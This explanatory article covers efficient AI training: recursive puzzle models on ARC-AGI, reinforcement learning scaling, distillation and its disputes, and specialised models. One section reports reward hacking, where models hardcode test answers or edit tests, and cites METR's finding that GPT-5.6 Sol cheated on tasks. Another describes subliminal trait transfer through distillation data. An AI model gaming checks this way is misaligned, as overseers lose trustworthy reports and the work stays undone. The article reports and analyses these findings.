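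On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, the model trained on 1,000 examples and solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. Enlarging the network to four layers, with about the same amount of computation, lowered accuracy to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried mixture of experts, and accuracy on new puzzles dropped sharply. She suspects that larger networks memorize such a small training set, though she says she has no theory to explain the result. If she is right, whether extra parameters help or harm depends on how much training data there is, so the Sudoku result is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens.

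The best architecture depended on the puzzle. On Sudoku, replacing attention with a simpler network that has fixed connections between the squares raised accuracy from 74.7% to 87.4%. The same change reduced accuracy on large mazes from 85.3% to zero.

Researchers are still working out why the loop helps. Keeping only one state lowered Sudoku accuracy to 71.9%, and splitting z into several lowered it to 77.6%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a rival proposal that the separate answer helps mainly by giving the network access to earlier steps. If so, one state and a shortcut from the start of each round could replace the separate answer.

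The model is best known for its scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "reflect the shape and colour it red", and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for AI systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each task, out of the two to ten people who tried it.

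For ARC-AGI, Jolicoeur-Martineau used 800 tasks from the first version or 1,120 from the second, plus 160 from a related collection. She made about 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids and swapping colours. Training took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. At their top speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could perform about 10²¹ operations in that time, around 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute.

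Her paper gives these scores, with two attempts allowed per puzzle:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

In "Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks", the Tiny Recursive Model beat most of the language models it was compared with on ARC-AGI, but Grok 4 did considerably better. A system built around Grok 4 specifically for ARC-AGI reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

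### What the recursive models learn

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model in the table was the Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor. Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, built it from two networks that update at different speeds, which it compared to the brain. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles and then analyzed its components. The model scored 32% on the benchmark's first version, compared with Sapient's result of 41% on public puzzles, and 2% on the second version.

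The brain-inspired part made little difference. Replacing it with an ordinary transformer of the same size gave a score within about 5 points of the original. The outer loop, which feeds an answer back into the model for another try, mattered much more. Allowing one refinement instead of none added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

Much of that benefit came from training with the loop. A model trained to refine its answers scored more than 15 points higher even when it could make only one pass at test time. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a similar result for the Tiny Recursive Model, which reached most of its final accuracy after the first recursion step. By contrast, taking the model's most common answer across 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle added 10.75 points over a single attempt.

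These models also solve puzzles differently from a language model, which reads the example pairs in its prompt and tries to work out the rule. The recursive models receive only the new grid and an identification number. They have to learn beforehand which rule goes with each number, by training on the example pairs from the test puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that replacing the number with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero.

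Training on the evaluation tasks isn't cheating, since the models never see the test answers, but it limits what the scores show. When ARC Prize trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on only the 400 evaluation tasks, without the other 560, the model still reached 31% on the public puzzles. Most of its ability came from training on the puzzles it was tested on. It could not answer a new puzzle without further training, so its score is evidence that a small network can learn a particular rule from a few examples, and weaker evidence that it can reason about unfamiliar problems.

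### How general models overtook them

General frontier models now outperform both recursive models by a wide margin. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for Anthropic's model in July 2026, nine months after the Tiny Recursive Model appeared. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts GPT-5.6 above 90% on both benchmarks. Developers may have trained these models on similar puzzles, so the scores could overstate how well they handle unfamiliar problems, but general models no longer score poorly enough on these benchmarks to need a specialized puzzle-solver.

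The cost per task does not clearly favour small models either. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model cost $1.48 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $1.68 on ARC-AGI-2, because each run included training. ARC Prize lists the best entry in its 2025 competition at 24% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20 per task. The Algorithmic Bridge describes GPT-5.6's cost per task as negligible, while ARC Prize found Claude Opus 5 slightly more expensive than earlier leaders. The figures for general models exclude training costs, which would be far higher than the cost of three days on four chips.

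ARC Prize awarded the Tiny Recursive Model first prize for papers in 2025. The model remains a strong demonstration of how much calculation can help a network with few parameters and little data. Its scores held up for less than a year as evidence that small recursive networks would outperform general models at reasoning.

### What makes an objective well specified

An objective is well specified to the extent that raising its score produces more of what people want. A company that pays translators by the word, for example, gets more words and may get worse translations. Training can go wrong in the same way, and a faster computer or a larger model will only raise the wrong score faster.

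Next-token prediction is a broad objective. Every token in the training text serves as a correct answer, so developers need no human labels. The scaling laws are the best evidence for this objective, because no other has shown such steady improvement over so wide a range of compute.

Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true or useful. If most web pages repeat a mistake, a model can lower its loss by repeating it. The objective also counts every token equally, so a wrong digit in a calculation may raise the loss no more than a harmless choice between "big" and "large". In 2022, OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model, further trained on examples and human preferences, to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model's further training had a goal closer to what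 the raters wanted, although the model was no better at predicting internet text.

### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a number with a known answer or running tests on a program. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

For example, suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in each correct attempt more likely, because it scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in each wrong attempt less likely, because it scored 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

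The method therefore needs problems that a model can solve some of the time. A model with random parameters would almost never write a correct proof, so it would almost never receive a reward. After pretraining on human text, some of its attempts succeed. The signal is also sparse, because a model may write 12,000 tokens of reasoning and receive a single score that doesn't show which steps helped. Next-token prediction would give it 12,000 separate corrections on a text of that length.

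In return, the reward is much closer to the goal. A correct answer is rewarded even if no person wrote the reasoning that led to it. In a recent example, Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 and then continued training it by reinforcement learning for three weeks, without changing the architecture. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%, according to Mistral's own figures, reported by Lautier.

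Automatic checks work best in mathematics and programming. There is no equivalent test for whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is wise, and a person or another model that judges such work can be wrong or swayed by flattery. Even a good checker makes mistakes, and these matter most on hard problems, where developers most want progress. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 5% of faulty programs. If a model writes a correct program 60% of the time, only about 3% of the programs it is rewarded for are faulty. If it writes a correct one 2% of the time, 71% of the rewarded programs are faulty.

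### Predicting in an abstract representation

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues for a third kind of objective. His joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts a summary of the missing part of an image or video rather than every pixel. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, and a model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

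A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has an encoder, which turns an image or video into a list of numbers called a representation. The developer hides part of a video, and a second network, the predictor, uses the representation of the visible part to predict the representation of the hidden part. The loss measures the distance between the predicted and actual representations. In a video of a street, if the encoder omits the leaves on the trees but keeps the position of a moving car, the model can predict accurately by learning how cars move.

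An encoder could satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every video the same representation, but the model would then be useless. Researchers call this collapse and need extra rules to prevent it. In one common method, a slowly updated copy of the encoder produces the target representations, and training does not adjust that copy directly.

The best evidence for JEPA comes from vision and robotics. Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot video. That version planned the movements of robot arms in two laboratories, picking up and placing objects without any training data from either laboratory. It chose actions by predicting which ones would bring the arm closer to a goal shown in a picture.

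A more direct test involved VL-JEPA, a later Meta model that learned to predict representations of text about images and videos. It outperformed a model that used the same vision encoder and training data but learned to predict the text token by token, and it did so with half as many trainable parameters. This supports the idea that a different objective can replace some scale, at least for tasks that involve vision.

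There is less evidence for LeCun's larger claim that language models are a dead end and that JEPAs will go further. No JEPA has shown anything like the range of abilities that next-token prediction has produced. V-JEPA 2 also needed a million hours of video, so a better objective did not remove the need for a lot of data.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than 10-fold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

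Scaling up reinforcement learning adds relatively little to total training compute at first. If reinforcement learning takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by about a third. A second tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and a third by about 8. Developers could therefore scale this stage very quickly for a few years, but after that, each further tenfold increase would take nearly as much compute as scaling up the whole training run tenfold.

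Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours finding out what the extra compute buys. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of attempts it got right on 1,000 held-out problems. They fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute.
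- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the model approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

This gives an S-curve when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. For example, a model might start at a 30% success rate, have a ceiling of 60%, and reach the halfway point of 45% after 10,000 chip-hours. If B is 1, doubling the compute raises the success rate to 50%, a second doubling raises it to 54%, and a third to about 57%.

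Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly forecast the run's progress up to 100,000. This gives reinforcement learning some of the predictability that scaling laws gave pretraining, although the researchers mainly tested the formula on problems similar to the training problems.

Different training methods had different performance ceilings. For example, small rounding differences made the program that generated the model's answers and the program that adjusted its parameters compute different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fit is right, no amount of compute would get the old method to 61%, so the improvement cannot be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain.

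The ceilings are less distinct than this example suggests. Once Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one method, undoing any one of them mostly made training less efficient and barely changed the ceiling. The precision fix then made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one.

A larger mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and had a much higher estimated performance ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, which Khatri and colleagues connect to Sutton's bitter lesson.

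The ceilings apply to one model and one set of problems, which the model practised repeatedly, so new problems might raise them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the curve usually flattens only very late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about equally well. In mathematics, both formulas were reliable for up to twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. The simpler formula must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, but a run that is still improving may not show where the improvement will stop.

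### Gains bought at the time of use

Reinforcement learning also often makes a model write more, because training rewards correct answers and models often find more of them by working through extra steps, checking results and trying again. A model that learns to do this can make good use of more inference compute, which gave developers a second way to increase scale after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at using the same number of tokens, or it can teach the model to use more of them. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that the second effect accounts for more of the benefit. From charts that OpenAI published for o1, he estimated that a 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics exam about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

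A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. At 104 billion operations per token, a 500-token answer from Mistral Large 4 takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, and a 15,000-token answer takes 30 times as many. If most of a model's improvement comes from longer answers, it may also cost more each time someone uses it.

Ord's estimate comes from the charts of one early reasoning model and may not hold for later ones. Inference gains also do not always require more tokens. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a player has to discover. OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning available and condensed older material when its memory filled up. The model scored higher with fewer tokens because its findings about each game were no longer lost.

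The software around a model can make as much difference as a new model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with one using OpenAI's own memory features. The model was the same in both cases, so pretraining compute and parameter count can't explain the gap.

The shift to reinforcement learning also helps explain why GPT-5 could be better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI's newsletter estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less, although OpenAI has not published the figures. The newsletter's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more from further training of a smaller model than from another very large pretraining run. OpenAI could in principle have used as much compute for this further training as it had used for GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more problems, practice environments and experiments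 than it could prepare before competitors released better models.

Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. Once OpenAI had learned how to scale the later stage and built enough data centres, it could increase compute for both stages together. On this account, GPT-5 shows that the most effective use of compute had changed, and compute could still be important.

### When the score and the goal separate

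A model under strong pressure to raise a score may raise it without doing the work. Given tests for a program, it might write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or change the tests. The score then goes up, but the program is useless for anything else.

The same problem affects measurement. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes because they passed the check.

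The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR did not consider its figures robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The lowest figure is probably the most useful for someone deciding whether to give the model a week's work, because an attempt that wrongly passes the check still leaves the work undone.

The result does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat, or that verifiable rewards caused the cheating. But developers often train models with the same kinds of automatic checks that METR and others use to test them. If a model can pass a check by cheating, more reinforcement learning on that check can make cheating more common while the success rate and any curve fitted to it keep rising.

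## Making small models from large ones

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, trains on the output of a larger one, the teacher. A developer whose larger model can already solve a set of problems can use this method to avoid much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from its probabilities. To learn from written answers, the teacher solves problems, the developer usually discards the wrong solutions, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token, as with any other training text. Anyone who can ask the teacher questions can do this. Learning from probabilities requires closer access, because the student has to match the probability the teacher gives to each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

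Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a loss function for one token that combines the original text with the teacher's probabilities. Without a small term that keeps training stable, it is:

L = (1 − λ) × [−log q(x)] + λ × [−τ² × Σ p(a) log q(a)]

- x is the token that actually comes next in the text.
- q(a) is the probability the student gives to token a, and p(a) is the teacher's. The sum runs over all possible tokens.
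- λ sets how much the teacher counts compared with the text.
- τ, the temperature, applies to the probabilities in the second part. Values above 1 make them more even, so unlikely tokens count for more.

The first part is the ordinary next-token loss, which uses only the correct token (the label). The second part uses the teacher's full set of probabilities, called a soft target.

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.3 and "bucket" 0.1. One student gives the same probabilities, while another swaps those of "mug" and "bucket". The ordinary loss is 0.51 for both, because both give "cup" 0.6. With the soft target and a temperature of 1, the losses are 0.90 and 1.12, so training corrects the second student. Without a teacher, that student would have to see many similar sentences to learn that people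 pour tea into mugs more often than buckets.

Researchers do not agree on why distillation works. One explanation is that soft targets give the small model extra information about the wrong answers, and another is that they make training less noisy.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning removes the parts of a trained model that contribute least to its output. Removing scattered parameters saves little time on most chips, which process numbers in regular blocks, so developers often remove whole layers or groups of connections. This makes the model worse, so developers retrain it to recover most of the lost quality, often with the original model as the teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B this way. A pruned model has less room for knowledge and may not relearn facts that rarely appear in the retraining text.

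Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. At 4 bits it takes up 4 GB, but each parameter can have only 16 different values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. One very large parameter can make the rounding much worse. If the range has to stretch to 7, the steps grow to about 1 and 0.234 becomes 0. Developers therefore give each small group of parameters its own range. Quantization usually does little harm at 8 bits, but the harm grows as the number of bits falls. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (Sharma and Mehta, 2025) recommends 4 or 8 bits for small models and says that this typically does not harm their ability to format output correctly. It gives no measurements to support this, and a correctly formatted answer can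 still be wrong.

### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues trained student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. A student's loss depended on its own size, the amount of text it trained on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

Using a better teacher model improved the student only up to a point, beyond which better teachers produced worse students. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to imitate.

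Distillation worked best when text or compute was limited. A model trained directly on text always caught up with a distilled model of the same size when given enough of either, though larger models needed more compute to do so.

The comparison also depends on which costs the developer counts. The total is roughly:

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

Here N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are their training token counts. The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's training text, and training the teacher.

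For example, suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Costs counted | Operations | Tokens the student could train on directly with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 100 billion |
| Also running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 333 billion |
| Also training the teacher | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 trillion |

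When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train the teacher, distillation always produced a worse student than using all the compute to train the student directly. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train it directly. Distillation can still save compute if the developer makes several students from the same teacher or also offers the teacher as a product.

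These experiments used one collection of English web text and measured loss, so they do not settle whether the same rules apply to reasoning.

### The DeepSeek-R1 comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. They fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 examples generated with R1, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter reasoning model.

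| Benchmark | Own reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on all four. It closed 78% of the gap between the other copy and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on the science questions. A much smaller student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training. On the science questions, the student scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Distillation seems to have passed on methods for solving mathematics problems more easily than it did scientific knowledge.

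The distilled model's advantage may come from seeing a teacher's solutions that it would not have found itself, while reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarizes research in which original models matched or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both could make many attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. In that case, reinforcement learning may only make the first attempt more likely to succeed.

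Later work suggests that DeepSeek's result does not generalize. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same questions, and only one of the base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved more with distillation. The students made a single pass over the training examples, and the researchers ran reinforcement learning themselves only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek's student may have done better partly because it was trained on so many of R1's answers.

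Developers can also combine the methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends distillation followed by reinforcement learning. It warns that distilled models do worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems, though it gives no data. Guo and colleagues also expected reinforcement learning to improve their student models substantially.

### Who paid for the ability

Much of the evidence for small models therefore shows that developers can compress a large model's ability after someone has paid to create it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the expensive model to explore and check solutions and the distilled model to produce them quickly.

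The compression itself can take very little compute. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about 1/4,300 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from.

The student's own pretraining also took a lot of compute. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for the 32-billion-parameter model means as much as 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. The student is small and takes little compute to run, but it depends on two very large training runs, one by Alibaba and one by DeepSeek.

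This makes it harder to compare how efficiently developers use compute, because a teacher model is one of the advantages that, according to Mertens and colleagues, can make a company look efficient. However, a student can outperform its teacher, as some of those trained by Busbridge and colleagues did by reaching a lower loss.

### How far small models get without a teacher

Small models can do well on general knowledge without copying a larger one. Li and colleagues' model, trained mostly on filtered web pages, came close to Llama-3 8B on MMLU. Small models may also be able to learn narrow puzzles with known answers without a larger model to copy, as the Tiny Recursive Model did with Sudoku.

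In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the scores of two smaller models on AIME, a difficult math competition. One was a dense model with 7 billion parameters and the other a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Their answers only grew longer and more repetitive. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Guo and colleagues had more success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialized in mathematics. Alibaba released it before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so its training text should not have contained any reasoning model's output. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's version trained to follow instructions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model, so training on R1's output may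 not account for the whole difference.

Searching for solutions can improve a small model further. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes rStar-Math, a method that explores many partial solutions and trains the model on the reasoning that passes a check. It credits the method with bringing small models to frontier-level performance in mathematics. However, a 236-billion-parameter model generated the first round of training data, so rStar-Math still relied partly on a teacher. DeepSeek tried a similar search and found it hard to scale, partly because text has far more possible next steps than a board game.

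Models that have had no teacher are also becoming hard to find. Guo and colleagues report that some of the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add such text intentionally, but DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from it anyway.

### What else passes from teacher to student

A student copies its teacher's faults as well as its abilities. If a teacher consistently describes nurses as women, its students will probably do the same. Busbridge and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the text used for distillation is unbiased.

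A developer can look for faults of this kind in the teacher's answers, but some traits may pass through text that appears unrelated to them. In a 2025 paper, Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
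3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by its teacher could pick up an unrelated preference from the teacher when both came from the same base model, or from closely matched ones, but generally not otherwise. Copies of a model have the same internal arrangement, so a change that makes one produce the other's numbers can also bring over the preference. A student much smaller than its teacher has a different base, so most distillation from large models to small ones probably does not meet this condition. The risk is greater when a company trains one version of a model on another version's output.

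The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in as much as 50.4% of its answers, but only when the test used the same background instructions as the training. With the same add-on and no instructions, the rate was 12.9%.

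Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence comes from open-weight models with a few billion parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues got reliable results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results too.

### Disputes over copying without permission

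A company that sells access to its model also gives competitors a way to collect training data. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled its models. The DeepSeek-R1 paper says that DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding synthetic data. That statement covers only pretraining, so it does not address whether DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models in later stages.

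The accusations became more detailed in 2026. In a letter to a US House committee dated 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies used outside services to get around access restrictions, and that they had moved from copying written reasoning to combining synthetic data, data cleaning and reinforcement-style training.

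On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate and said that leading laboratories routinely use it on their own models, but it objected that these companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. According to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*, Google DeepMind also reported theft of intellectual property from its systems that month but did not name those responsible. Mint added that the three companies Anthropic named had not responded publicly.

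Sixteen million exchanges would be 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students, so copying on that scale could plausibly matter. But that count doesn't show how many exchanges were used in training or how much they improved the resulting models. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. As Liu reported in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026), the company used the case to argue for US controls on chip exports, saying that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

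In an advisory on 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that Anthropic has separately attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories based in China, and that none of these disclosures measures how much the wider Chinese industry relies on distillation.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A spokesperson called the claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The charge of a double standard has some support outside China, where Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused American developers of training on other people's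 work without permission. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of widespread distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

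## Task-targeted systems compared with general models

Distillation makes a model smaller but usually leaves it able to attempt any kind of request. A developer can also save resources by giving up that breadth. A task-targeted system is a model, or a set of models, that its developer built or tuned for a limited and stated task. There are three main kinds:

- Purpose-built models have their own training data and architecture. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example.
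- Fine-tuned language models start out as general models and then train further on examples of one task.
- Pipelines contain several models and send each request to the cheapest one that can handle it.

### Purpose-built models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network then refines a table of relationships between positions, and a final stage turns the table into coordinates for the protein's atoms.

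*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports AlphaFold's results in a 2020 competition to predict unpublished protein structures. Its median error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best system. The network has about 93 million parameters. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's chips and used at most about a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute.

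Weather forecasting is a similar case. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, has 37 million parameters and learned from 39 years of global weather records. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and repeats this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one chip. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast still depends on physics-based models, because they help produce both its training records and the starting conditions for each forecast.

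The alternatives to both systems were other specialized programs, because no general language model was a serious competitor. The results show that a small network can be the best available tool when the data has a form that ordinary text doesn't capture and correct answers exist in nature to train on, but not that a small language model can beat a large one at a task involving language.

### Chess

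Chess engines are also purpose-built. Stockfish, one of the strongest, combines a fast search through possible moves with a small neural network that evaluates positions. It runs on consumer hardware and plays better than any human. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an O'Reilly article, contrasts it with ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which have often made illegal moves.

Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter chess language model from scratch on a Mac mini. It correctly predicted 27% of human players' next moves. He did not test a frontier model on the same games, and predicting a person's move is a different task from finding the best one. The experiment shows that one person can build a specialized model with modest hardware, but it does not show that such a model beats a general one.

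Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on chess positions paired with the best moves, and it reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish set to fixed levels of strength. That is closer to the level of a good club player than to the professional level they claim, since grandmasters usually have ratings above 2500. In 2023, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher had already estimated that a general model, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at about 1750, although it made an illegal move in roughly one game in six. The two ratings come from different tests, so the small difference between them means little.

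Narrowing a model further can leave too little data to train it well. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that follows written instructions about style, such as to play like a named player. Its developers also fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 14 players' games, but those copies mostly failed because imitating one person well would take far more games than exist online. On 1,398 new games by ten of the players, the dedicated copies picked the player's exact move 55.5% of the time, only slightly more often than one version of the prompted model (54.6%).

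### The argument for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for fine-tuned small models. It is a position paper by Nvidia researchers that reports no experiment of its own, and several of its examples are Nvidia's models and software. It defines a small model as one that runs on a consumer device quickly enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. It argues from seven premises that such models are powerful enough for most of the work in agents, suit that work better than larger models and cost less.

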